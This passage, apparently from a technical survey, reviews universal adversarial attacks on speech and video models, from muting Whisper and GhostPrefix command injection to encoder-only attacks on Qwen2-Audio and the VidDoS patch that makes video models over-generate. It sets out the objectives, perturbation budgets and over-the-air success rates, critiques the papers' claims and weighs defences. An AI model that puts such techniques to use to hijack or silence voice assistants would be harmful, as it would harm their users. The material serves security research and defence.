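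Universal perturbations can also help defenders. A detector retrained on new kinds of fake speech tends to forget the old ones, and keeping all the old recordings takes a lot of storage. In *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Li, Li and Hong (2025) instead store one perturbation that makes the old detector mistake genuine speech for fake. During retraining, they add it to the features of genuine speech and use the result in place of the old fakes. After training on three datasets in turn, the average equal error rate was 8.3%, compared with 16.0% for ordinary retraining. The improvement came entirely from the two older datasets. On the newest one, the error rate rose from 2.8% to 9.5%.

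## Short sounds that need no alignment with the speech

Noise that covers a whole utterance suits a recording better than live speech, because the attacker can align the noise with the recording, mix the two and play the result. The attacker doesn't know when a live speaker will start or how long they will talk, so noise like Neekhara and colleagues', which has to start exactly when the recording does, would be misaligned with the speech.

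A short pattern can be repeated to cover speech of any length, but it may still need to be aligned with the speech. In their 2020 paper *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues pointed out that Xie and colleagues had mixed their repeating noise with the speech before passing the mixture to the speaker recogniser. The AdvPulse attack uses a half-second sound meant to work wherever it falls in the speech. Later attacks play a sound before the speech, so the two don't have to overlap.

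### Training over random delays

Half a second of sound can change the result for a longer recording because speaker recognisers and command classifiers combine information from all frames into one prediction. Li and colleagues first tested this on a single recording, where a sound of about 0.16 seconds made the model identify a different speaker, whether the sound fell on a word or in a pause.

To make the position irrelevant, they average the loss over it:

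$$\min_\delta\;\mathbb E_{x,\;\tau\sim U(0,\,n-l)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x+\mathrm{Shift}(\delta,\tau)),\,y_t\big)+\alpha\|\delta\|_2\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the length of the recording, $l$ the length of the sound, $\tau$ the delay and $y_t$ the label the attacker wants. The second term keeps the sound quiet. The delay never exceeds $n-l$, so the objective covers only sounds that lie entirely inside the recording. A spoken command lasts one second, or 16,000 samples, so a half-second sound can start at 8,001 different positions. The circular perturbation for video uses the same kind of average, but over only 16 shifts.

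Another term makes the sound more like a short piece of birdsong, which resembles a phone notification. For playback through a loudspeaker, Li and colleagues also trained the sound with measured room impulse responses and background noise.

They attacked an x-vector system with ten enrolled speakers and a classifier of ten commands, such as "yes" and "stop". For each system they computed 90 sounds, one for each pair of true and target labels. A sound that turns "stop" into "go" is therefore universal across recordings of "stop" but not across words, although the paper describes the attack as working on arbitrary speech. This limitation matters little for speaker recognition, because the attacker often knows who will be speaking, but to change a command the attacker has to guess what the victim will say.

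| Setting | Speaker recognition | Command recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the file, average over delays | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Office, first layout | 82.7% | 91.1% |
| Office, second layout | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| Apartment | 92.9% | 86.7% |
| Parked car, engine off | 96% | 100% |
| Car at 30 to 40 mph | 74% | 78% |

The digital result for commands comes from 900,000 tests, but these use only 200 recordings, each with nine target labels and 500 delays. The indoor tests are more convincing than most physical tests of audio attacks, because the loudspeaker was more than 2.5 metres from the microphone and the sound was quieter than the speech. Four volunteers also spoke commands live while the sound played, and the attack failed in only 3 of 240 attempts. In a separate distance test, success fell from 100% at 1 metre to 62% at 5 metres.

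The method works less well on transcripts, where no pooling step spreads the effect of a short sound over the whole output. In one example, a sound that covered only the word "kitchen" made DeepSpeech transcribe "kitchen lights off" as "unlock the door". But the effect usually faded after two or three words, and an eight-word command needed two sounds. Li and colleagues give no success rate for these examples.

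### Muting Whisper

Recognisers that generate text one token at a time are vulnerable to a prefix, a sound played before the speech. Lu and colleagues used one to make the LAS recogniser output "thank you" and stop. *Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) later used a prefix to make Whisper stop immediately and transcribe nothing.

Whisper's decoder starts from special tokens that specify the language and the task. It then predicts one token of text after another until it predicts an end-of-text token. The attacker looks for a prefix $p$ that makes this the first prediction for all $J$ training recordings:

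$$\max_{\|p\|_\infty\le 0.02}\;\sum_{j=1}^{J}\log P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid p\oplus x_j\big)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the speech $x_j$ follows the prefix. If the end-of-text token has a probability of 1% on one recording and 90% on another, the first lowers the sum by 4.6 and the second by only 0.1. The optimisation therefore concentrates on recordings that the model still transcribes. It also only has to control one token, whereas noise that empties a CTC recogniser's transcript has to make the blank the most probable output at every frame.

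The prefix lasts 0.64 seconds (10,240 samples at 16,000 samples per second). Its amplitude is limited to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 655 in a 16-bit recording. That is above 400, the highest limit in Neekhara and colleagues' experiments, but the prefix ends before anybody speaks. Raina and colleagues expect it to sound like static.

They computed a separate prefix for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny (39 million parameters) to medium (769 million), using about five hours of LibriSpeech. On new LibriSpeech recordings, the prefixes muted the models 97.8% to 99.7% of the time. A random sound of the same kind had no effect. The prefixes also worked on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and short recordings by volunteers, where the lowest success rate was 92.4%.

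Most failures occurred on longer speech. For the tiny multilingual model, the unattacked transcripts averaged 75 words where the attack failed and 18 where it succeeded. Even when the attack failed, it removed most of the text, leaving 11 words on average. The medium model kept 25 words out of 43 in its failures. These results provide little evidence about long recordings, since the test recordings from LibriSpeech and the TED talks average only six to eight seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks, so a prefix at the start of an hour-long talk would be present only in the first chunk.

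Raina and colleagues also tested whether prefixes computed to mute Whisper when it transcribes English would mute it when it translates other languages into English. The table shows the share of recordings muted.

| Multilingual model | English, transcribed | French, translated | German, translated | Russian, translated | Korean, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 99.6% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
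| Base | 99.5% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small | 98.7% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium | 97.8% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

The attack carries over well only on the smallest model. Raina and colleagues suggest that it weakens as the language becomes less like English, but on the small model it worked best on Korean. The test also changes both the language and the task, so separating their effects would require another test, such as transcribing French.

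### Why a muting prefix fails on other models

A prefix computed on the tiny model never muted the base, small or medium models, and one computed on medium never muted the other three. Wong and Shen (2025) found the same between the English-only tiny and small models in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*. Their prefixes muted the model they were made for on 80% and 95% of recordings, and the other model on none.

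Raina and colleagues attribute this to the end-of-text token having no real sound. Each model stores a vector for every token. The vector for "boy" is close to the one for "boys" in all the models, but the end-of-text token has different neighbours in each. They therefore propose that two models should share a muting sound if the token's position relative to real words differs between them no more than is usual for a word.

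Their experiments don't support the test very well. A prefix optimised on three English-only models together muted both tiny and base more than 98% of the time, although this pair clearly fails the test. The multilingual tiny and medium models pass it, yet prefixes computed on either had no effect on the other. A sound that mutes both may still exist, but optimising on either model alone didn't find it. Joint optimisation isn't a reliable solution either, because no prefix muted more than two of the models used to compute it.

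### Switching from transcription to translation

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, use a prefix to change Whisper's task. An operator has set the model to transcribe French, and the attacker, who can't change this setting, wants English text. For each training recording, the attacker first runs the model in translation mode and stores the English translation. The attacker then optimises a single prefix to make these translations as probable as possible in transcription mode.

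The next table gives results for the medium model on French speech. BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference English translation, and higher is better.

| Setting | Largest sample | Length of prefix | Average probability that the text is English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, no attack | – | – | 0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe, weak prefix | 0.02 | 0.64 s | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe, medium prefix | 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62.4% | 11.0 |
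| Transcribe, strong prefix | 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate, no attack | – | – | 100% | 17.4 |

The strong prefix makes the model translate about as well as it does in translation mode. But samples in an ordinary audio file stay between −1 and 1, so a limit of 2.0 doesn't constrain them, and a normal file or loudspeaker would cut off any values outside that range. The realistic result is the 43% for the weak prefix. That prefix has the same length and loudness as the one that mutes this model almost every time, so changing the task seems much harder than stopping the output.

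The 43% is an average over recordings that come out either almost entirely in English or almost entirely in French. A stronger prefix switches more recordings to English but doesn't produce a mixture of languages within a recording. This is plausible for a decoder that conditions each word on the previous ones, since a sentence that starts in English tends to continue in English.

With the strong prefix, the model also output English for German, Russian and Korean speech more than 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than in translation mode. One reason is that the prefix sometimes caused the model to add words that weren't in the speech. For example, 167 translations from Russian began with "however, it is clear that", compared with one without the attack.

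### Inserting, replacing or degrading the text

Liu and colleagues turn this side effect into a goal. Their attack, GhostPrefix, has three versions, each with its own objective:

- To insert a cue, the attacker sets the desired output to a chosen phrase followed by the model's normal transcript, and lowers the ordinary training loss for this combined text. The loss also covers the normal transcript, so the optimisation penalises a prefix that damages the rest of the sentence.
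- To replace the transcript, the attacker uses one fixed sentence as the desired output for every recording. The model has to write the sentence and then the end-of-text token, as in the muting attack.
- To degrade the transcript, the attacker ignores the text and moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the clean speech, measured by the mean squared difference.

The third objective was necessary because raising the loss for the correct text hardly worked on large models. On Whisper large-v3, this approach produced a word error rate of only 0.16, compared with 1.03 for the feature-based objective.

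Liu and colleagues tested 13 open models from four families: Whisper, wav2vec 2.0, and two versions of Omnilingual ASR, one with CTC and one with a language model as its decoder. They computed 29 prefixes, one for each model and goal, and tested them on LibriSpeech. In these digital tests, the inserted phrase was always "Give me a wrong answer", and the replacement was a command to open a website.

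| Goal | Models in the digital tests | Length of prefix | Digital result | Average success over the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a phrase | 13 | 1 to 1.5 s | 97.6% success | 91.5% |
| Replace the whole transcript | 8 | 1.75 to 3 s | 93.4% success | 89.5% |
| Degrade the transcript | 8 | 0.5 to 1 s | Word error rate 1.18 | not tested |

The paper's results for individual models average 94.4% for replacement and 1.17 for the word error rate, so the headline figures are slightly off.

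The eight models in the last two rows all generate text one piece at a time. The five CTC models appear only in the first row. This fits with an earlier result, in which Lu and colleagues could not make a CTC recogniser output a short phrase alone, because it still transcribes the speech after the prefix. Inserting a phrase is much easier, since the model only has to recognise the phrase in the prefix.

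A recording of someone saying "give me a wrong answer" would also insert the phrase, so the attack is only interesting if people nearby don't hear the words. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted prefix may sound like distorted speech, so for playback in a room they shape it to resemble a phone notification or a car horn. Twenty listeners rated the naturalness of these prefixes at 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds. They didn't ask the listeners whether they could make out any words, which matters more than naturalness.

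The inserted phrase also disturbs the rest of the transcript more on Whisper models than on CTC models. An attack counts as successful if the transcript begins with the phrase, even if the text after it changes. In that remaining text, the word error rate relative to the normal transcript averaged 3% on the CTC models and 15% on the six Whisper models.

The models also differed on degradation, where the overall word error rate was 1.18. All six Whisper models scored between 0.997 and 1.034, close to the 1.0 that an empty transcript would receive. The two Omnilingual models scored 1.51 and 1.81, so they must have added many extra words. The word error rate alone doesn't show whether Whisper produced empty transcripts or invented text, and an operator would notice an empty transcript sooner.

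### Over the air

For the physical tests, Liu and colleagues added up to two seconds of silence before and after the prefix during training, along with simulated rooms, loudspeaker filters and noise. They then played the prefixes in an office, an apartment and a car.

The averages of 91.5% and 89.5% come from fewer models than the digital averages, because Liu and colleagues tested insertion on three models and replacement on two. But they used more sentences, with up to five inserted phrases, including "Give me a wrong answer", and three new replacements, such as "Disable the alarm". In the apartment, insertion succeeded 84% to 92% of the time. In a car moving at 40 to 50 mph, insertion succeeded 77% to 83% of the time and replacement 73%. They tested each model on only two speech recordings indoors and one in the car, played repeatedly, so the results show more about the effects of rooms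 and background noise than of different speech.

In the indoor tests, the loudspeaker stood 20 centimetres from the laptop for insertion and 10 centimetres for replacement. An attacker would therefore need a device on the same desk, or control over a loudspeaker already there. The AdvPulse tests reached more than ten times that distance, though against models with only ten possible answers.

### What the attacker still has to time

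Liu and colleagues call GhostPrefix "truly synchronization-free" and contrast it with AdvPulse, which plays its sound during an utterance. The claim is correct in the narrow sense that the attacker doesn't have to match the prefix sample by sample to the speech. The silence added in training also allows a gap of up to two seconds before the first word.

But the order still matters. In training, the prefix always comes before the speech and never overlaps with it, so it isn't optimised for use on a person who is already talking. AdvPulse's sounds are optimised for that case. Wong and Shen found some evidence that position matters for Whisper when they inserted muting sounds at different points in the first second of the recording. The sounds worked best at the start. However, they ran most of their tests only once, and only on two small models.

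Liu and colleagues also tested GhostPrefix in live conversation. Five volunteers spoke freely to a laptop running Whisper-base while a loudspeaker played the prefixes, and the researchers report high success rates for both insertion and replacement. But they played each prefix as the person began to speak or during a natural pause, so the timing still had to be chosen. The paper gives no separate results for these two cases and none for prefixes played in the middle of a sentence.

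They also suggest playing the prefix at regular intervals, which would remove the need to choose a moment, but most attempts would fail. Suppose a loudspeaker plays a one-second prefix every ten seconds, and a voice assistant records two seconds of silence before the user's question. The whole prefix fits into the silence only if it starts during the first second, which has a 10% chance of happening. A three-second prefix, the longest that Liu and colleagues used, would never fit.

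The recogniser's software also determines what counts as the start. A program that cuts the audio at every pause and transcribes each piece separately gives the attacker a new chance after each one. In one demonstration, a prefix played shortly before the end of a meeting added "Next week's meeting is cancelled" to an automatic note-taker's transcript, so the prefix doesn't have to come at the beginning of the recording. A program that records one long passage and transcribes it afterwards might give the attacker far fewer chances, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare ways of dividing the audio.

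### Unknown recognisers and simple defences

Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a prefix made for one model works on another, leaving this to future work. Muting prefixes didn't transfer at all, which is a reason for doubt. Inserted phrases might transfer better, because ordinary words, unlike the end-of-text token, have sounds that all recognisers learn.

One of their demonstrations suggests otherwise. A prefix inserted "Give me a wrong answer" into a voice assistant's Whisper transcript, but Zoom's transcription service transcribed the same scene without the phrase. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people wouldn't hear the words either. It's better evidence that the prefix failed on a different recogniser, though a single trial isn't conclusive.

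If prefixes rarely transfer between recognisers, an operator could detect them by running two different recognisers and comparing the transcripts. A muted transcript would stand out because the second recogniser would still return text. Raina and colleagues mention this defence but consider it computationally demanding, because each additional model must be run in full.

Filtering the sound takes less computation. Wong and Shen found that removing frequencies above roughly 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened a muting prefix more than other cut-offs did, whereas the compression used in telephone networks had no effect. The filter may be less useful against GhostPrefix, which is already trained for playback with random cut-offs between 4 and 8 kHz. MP3 compression reduced AdvPulse's success against speaker recognition from 99% to 26%, but it also cut the recogniser's accuracy on normal speech from 98% to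 53%. Against command recognition, AdvPulse's success rate stayed at 96% or higher under compression and all the other processing that Li and colleagues tried.

A defence that adds sound may work better against prefixes. Liu and colleagues observed that short clicks or claps over the prefix noticeably reduced its success, while steady noise barely did. They suggest a server could add such clicks to the first second or so of every recording. They don't report how much this would help, or how many of the user's first words it would spoil.

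## Audio and video language models

An audio language model can answer questions about a recording as well as transcribe or translate speech, which is all Whisper can do. A video language model can answer questions about a clip. Both produce free text, so the attacker has no fixed label, mask or transcript to change, and the altered input may come with any question.

### From an encoder to free text

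Qwen2-Audio, an open model that several of these attacks target, takes its audio encoder from Whisper large-v3. The encoder turns the spectrogram into a sequence of vectors, and a pooling layer halves the sequence's length. A language model with seven billion parameters then receives the vectors and a text prompt, such as "Transcribe the speech", and generates its answer one token at a time.

A video language model first samples a few frames from the clip, perhaps 8 or 16. A visual encoder turns the frames into vectors, and an adapter compresses the vectors, often by averaging neighbouring ones, before passing them to the language model.

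The language model receives sound and images only through the encoder. If an attacker can make the encoder produce the vectors of a different recording, the language model has no other source of information about the original. The attacker doesn't control the text prompt, just as an attacker on SAM doesn't control where the user clicks.

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can also craft audio and video that bypass these models' safety training.

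### Success without a fixed set of answers

Two answers can share hardly a word and mean the same, so counting changed outputs would greatly overstate an attack. Researchers instead choose a measure that fits the attacker's goal, and each choice leaves something out:

| Goal | Usual measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen sentence | Share of outputs that match it exactly | Whether the model would act on the sentence |
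| Silence | Share of empty outputs, average length | Outputs that are long but useless |
| A different task | Language of the output, word error rate | Partial obedience to the original prompt |
| Very long output | Number of tokens, seconds of delay | Anything beyond the length limit in the test |
| Wrong choices | Share of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions | How many answers were wrong without the attack |
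| Worse answers | Score from another language model | Errors by the model that does the scoring |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, use the last of these measures, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a reference answer. In one of their examples, the attacked model mistook a Mercedes for a Fiat but still correctly described non-Newtonian fluids, which it could do from general knowledge. A correct answer under attack therefore doesn't prove that the model still processes the video properly.

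### A sound that overrides the prompt

In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio and Granite-Speech, an eight-billion-parameter IBM model, with prefixes like those that mute Whisper. They computed the prefixes with white-box access. The table gives the share of LibriSpeech recordings for which the model produced no text.

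| Length of prefix | Qwen2-Audio, greedy | Qwen2-Audio, beam | Granite-Speech, greedy | Granite-Speech, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 s | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.6 s | 95.5% | 95.8% | 74.0% | 17.3% |
| 3.2 s | 100.0% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 46.0% |
| 6.4 s | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.1% |

A 0.64-second prefix worked on Whisper but failed completely on Granite-Speech. The decoding method also affects whether the attack works. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so the attack only has to make the end token the most likely first token. Beam search keeps several candidate texts, five in this case, and compares them at the end. The settings for Granite-Speech favour longer texts, so a full sentence can still score higher than an empty output.

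The 3.2-second prefix for Qwen2-Audio also worked under prompts that Ma and colleagues hadn't used to compute it. When the prompt asked for a French translation or the speaker's gender, the prefix muted at least 97% of recordings in four English datasets, except in one test on TED talks, where it muted 85%. With the transcription prompt, it muted 92% of French recordings, 94% of Japanese, 98% of Chinese and 74% of German. Changing only the language therefore lowered the muting rate only slightly, except for German. The tests on Whisper had changed the language and the task together.

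A second kind of prefix is meant to change the task. When the prompt asked for a French translation, the prefix made the model produce an English transcript instead. The word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% the model reaches when the prompt asks for a transcript. But when the prompt asked for the speaker's gender in French, the model still answered the question with 91.5% accuracy, though in English. This prefix seems to have overridden the requested language more than the task. Ma and colleagues had used the model's own transcripts as targets. With human transcripts as targets, the model often transcribed the speech instead of answering, and accuracy on the gender question fell to 56%.

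Ma and colleagues also tried to silence only some speakers. One prefix produced empty transcripts for 92% of the recordings of women and 15% of those of men. Another did so for 93% of Chinese recordings and no English ones, but it raised the word error rate on English from 5.6% to 14.9%, so it still damaged many transcripts it was supposed to leave alone. Ma and colleagues consider this the first selective universal attack, although Li and colleagues had hidden a single action from a video classifier in 2018 with a similar two-part objective.

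### Steering the encoder alone

Computing any of these prefixes requires gradients through the whole model. According to a later paper, so did the attack in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025). Sadasivan and colleagues made Qwen2-Audio respond as if someone had spoken its wake phrase, "Hey Qwen", and lowered the quality of its answers by playing noise in the background.

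A company may keep its language model secret but build it on a public encoder such as Whisper's. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, therefore compute the noise without using the language model at all. They turn the command they want into synthetic speech, run it through the encoder and store the resulting vectors $h^*_1,\dots,h^*_L$. Then they look for one perturbation that makes any recording produce nearly the same vectors:

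$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.02}\;\mathbb E_x\left[\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t(x+\delta),\,h^*_t\big)\Big)\right]$$

Here $h_t(x+\delta)$ is the encoder's vector at time step $t$ for the altered recording. The loss compares the vectors step by step, so the sounds of the command have to appear in the right order. It also ignores the vectors' lengths, so every step counts equally, whereas a single cosine over the whole sequence would depend mostly on the steps with the longest vectors. The target is fixed, like the segmentation map of a street scene that Metzen and colleagues made a model output.

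Ziv and colleagues computed one perturbation for each command on LibriSpeech and tested it on 1,000 recordings from each of three datasets. MInDS-14 contains telephone-quality speech in three English accents, and Speech Commands contains one-second recordings of single words.

| Test recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
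| MInDS-14 | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Speech Commands | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Random noise with the same limit never succeeded. "Hey Qwen" did worst on Speech Commands. Ziv and colleagues suggest this is because the recordings are so short, but the longest command did best on the same recordings, so recording length can't be the main reason. The unusual name may be harder to produce, even though Ziv and colleagues also accepted spellings such as "Quinn".

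An attempt counts as successful if the model's transcript matches the command exactly, apart from capitalization, punctuation and spacing. Success shows that the noise can replace the speaker's words with the attacker's. Whether an assistant would then obey a command to unlock a door also depends on its instructions and on what it may do without confirmation.

Leaving out the language model makes the optimisation 3.7 times as fast and halves the memory it needs. At the reported speeds, the full 30,000 steps would take about one hour instead of nearly four. This comparison covers only speed and memory, not whether ignoring the language model makes the attack less successful.

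Ziv and colleagues describe the noise as imperceptible because its amplitude is small and it hardly changes the spectrogram, but they ran no listening test. The amplitude limit of 0.02 is the same as for the prefixes that mute Whisper. Raina and colleagues expected those prefixes to sound like static, and this noise is played over the speech instead of before it.

The main argument for the attack is that one perturbation could work on every product built on the same encoder. Ziv and colleagues tested transfer to new speakers and datasets, but only on Qwen2-Audio. Retraining the encoder along with the language model would change the vectors it produces. Muting prefixes also failed to transfer between Whisper models, which suggests that even related encoders can respond very differently.

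### A patch that makes video models write too much

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026) slow down video language models in *VIDDoS*, much as phantom boxes slow down an object detector. Each additional token takes time, so a model that should answer "yes" or "no" becomes slow if it writes hundreds of words. The attacker puts the same small patch in a corner of every frame. The patch has to work on any video, because there is no time to compute a new one during a live stream.

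The patch minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- The first is the cross-entropy for a long, repetitive target text. The opening tokens have a higher weight, because a model that starts on the repetitive text tends to continue it.
- The second is the total probability of "Yes", "No" and the end token at the first step. It stops the model from giving the short answer that the question calls for.
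- The third discourages the end token over the first $K$ steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{stop}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log\big(1-p_k(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $p_k(\text{end})$ is the probability of the end token at step $k$. The loss has the same form as the one used to hide an action from a video classifier, with the end token in place of the action.

In a test, Qwen3-VL wrote 58 tokens on average with the first loss alone and 173 with all three. Removing only the second loss reduced the output to 135 tokens, and removing only the third reduced it to 169. The third loss therefore contributes almost nothing, although Tang and colleagues describe both drops as significant.

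The table compares normal and attacked outputs. BDDX and D²-City contain driving videos, and VideoSimpleQA contains general videos. Tang and colleagues capped every output at 512 tokens, so some would otherwise have been longer.

| Videos | Model | Tokens, clean / attacked | Seconds, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDDX | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 28 / 334 | 1.1 / 9.4 |
| BDDX | Qwen3-VL | 2 / 395 | 0.2 / 15.6 |
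| BDDX | Video-LLaVA | 2 / 411 | 0.4 / 11.5 |
| D²-City | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 3 / 164 | 0.7 / 4.9 |
| D²-City | Qwen3-VL | 2 / 255 | 0.7 / 10.7 |
| D²-City | Video-LLaVA | 2 / 234 | 0.4 / 6.6 |
| VideoSimpleQA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 89 / 352 | 2.7 / 9.7 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Qwen3-VL | 29 / 170 | 1.2 / 6.9 |
| VideoSimpleQA | Video-LLaVA | 31 / 463 | 1.1 / 12.7 |

The headline figure of a 205-fold increase comes from a model that normally outputs two tokens. Average length grows only 4 to 15 times where normal answers are longer. The paper also reports that delay grew more than 15-fold, but 15 is the number of seconds added for Qwen3-VL on BDDX, and the actual ratio there is almost 100. The lengths are also uncertain, because the paper gives different figures for Qwen3-VL on BDDX without explaining why. It reports 395 tokens in the main experiment, 173 in the test of the three losses and 487 in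 a test of random sampling.

A patch computed on driving videos from BDDX also lengthened LLaVA-NeXT-Video's output on driving videos from D²-City, to 487 tokens. It did not lengthen output on the general videos in VideoSimpleQA, where the model produced 63 tokens with the patch and 89 without an attack.

Tang and colleagues chose a patch because they expect video models to filter out faint noise. Frame sampling discards most frames, along with any noise made for those frames. Pooling averages neighbouring features, so small changes in different directions partly cancel. A patch is present in whichever frames the model samples, and it changes a few features strongly rather than all of them slightly.

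Their experiments fit this explanation but don't establish it. Two older attacks that spread noise over the frames never produced more than 7 tokens on the driving videos, where the normal answer has 2 or 3. In a direct comparison on Qwen3-VL, added noise left the output at 2 tokens, while the patch raised it to 173. But the patch could use any colours, while the noise had to stay faint, so the two signals differed in strength as well as form. The paper also labels this noise "patch delta", which suggests that it covered only the area of the patch. Frame sampling can't remove a universal perturbation that is the same in every frame. Faint noise over the whole frame may instead be too weak to keep a model producing such unnatural output.

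Larger patches produced more tokens, with 95 for a 48-pixel square, 173 for a 96-pixel square and 308 for a 224-pixel square. The patch replaces the pixels in a corner of the video and would be visible to anyone watching, although Tang and colleagues call the change inconspicuous because it stays in the corner.

Delays can add up in a car. If the system asks the model a new question every two seconds and each answer takes ten seconds to generate, the first answer arrives 10 seconds after its question, the second 18 seconds after and the third 26 seconds after. Tang and colleagues simulate such a queue and compare the delay with the 2.72 seconds a driver needs to take back control. Their simulation assumes that the system waits for each complete answer. A developer who needs only "yes" or "no" could avoid most of the delay by stopping the model after a few tokens, but the patch would still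 have suppressed the answer.

### Perturbed images that affect clean ones

An attacker who posts images online can't choose which other images a model will process with them. *LAMP* therefore applies two perturbations to two of the images and leaves the rest unchanged. The attacker computes the perturbations on one public model, Mantis-CLIP, and uses them against other models.

The language model receives the tokens of all the images in one sequence. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of the tokens it has access to. *LAMP* rewards clean tokens for giving more weight to perturbed ones:

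$$\mathcal L_{\text{contagious}}=-\sum_{i\ \text{clean}}\;\sum_{j\ \text{perturbed}}\bar a_{ij}$$

Here $\bar a_{ij}$ is the attention weight from clean token $i$ to perturbed token $j$, averaged over all attention calculations in all layers. A token's weights add up to 1, so more attention to the perturbed images leaves less for the other tokens. Four other losses lower the probability of the correct answer, disturb the model's internal features and attention, and make the attack less dependent on the images' positions.

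Across seven models and five benchmarks, *LAMP*'s perturbations led to wrong answers 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attacks. On MVBench, a video benchmark, the rates were 80.0% and 63.1%. These rates include mistakes the models would make without an attack, but such mistakes don't explain the differences between attacks, which were tested on the same questions. *LAMP*'s error rate was 71.9% on Mantis-CLIP, the model used to compute the perturbations, and 79.9% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Attacks rarely work better on models they weren't made for, and the earlier attacks also had higher error rates on Qwen-VL-Chat, so that model probably makes more mistakes even without an attack.

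The evidence that the damage spreads to clean images is less direct. The contagious loss more than doubled an index combining clean tokens' attention to perturbed tokens with the difference between their features. But the paper gives two figures for how much the loss affects answers. Removing it lowers attack success on one benchmark from 73.4% to 70.3% in one table, but to 61.1% in an appendix. Many of the questions ask the model to compare images, so perturbing one image can be enough to cause a wrong answer. Questions about a clean image alone would test the spread more directly.

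In these language models, a token has access only to earlier tokens, so an image at the end can affect the text that follows but not the images before it. Perturbing the first two images worked best, as one would expect if the effect spreads forward. But perturbing the last two was only slightly less effective, which suggests that much of the damage reaches the answer through the text tokens and doesn't need to pass through other images.

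### One pattern for all videos or a new one for each

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' CAVALRY-V trains a generator that produces new noise for the frames of each video it receives, so the noise is not a universal perturbation. Poursaeed and colleagues' universal version, by contrast, kept one output and discarded the generator. CAVALRY-V's training pushes a small surrogate model's answer away from the reference answer, and the features of the altered frames away from those of the clean frames. The generator is trained first on hundreds of millions of captioned images and only at the end on videos.

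Zhang and colleagues compared their own attack, a generator with a budget of 16, with X-Transfer, a universal perturbation computed for image-and-text models. They added the X-Transfer perturbation unchanged to every frame. Neither attack used the seven models under test, which include GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On average, X-Transfer lowered the models' scores by about 8% and the generator lowered them by about 10%. GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 1.88 to 1.71 with X-Transfer and to 1.70 with the generator.

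These losses are small compared with the collapse of SAM or YOLOv3, even at a larger budget. Still, they show that faint noise over whole frames can partly survive sampling and pooling, though the VidDoS results alone might suggest otherwise. A single fixed pattern also keeps about four fifths of the generator's effect, and the attacker doesn't have to run a network on every frame.
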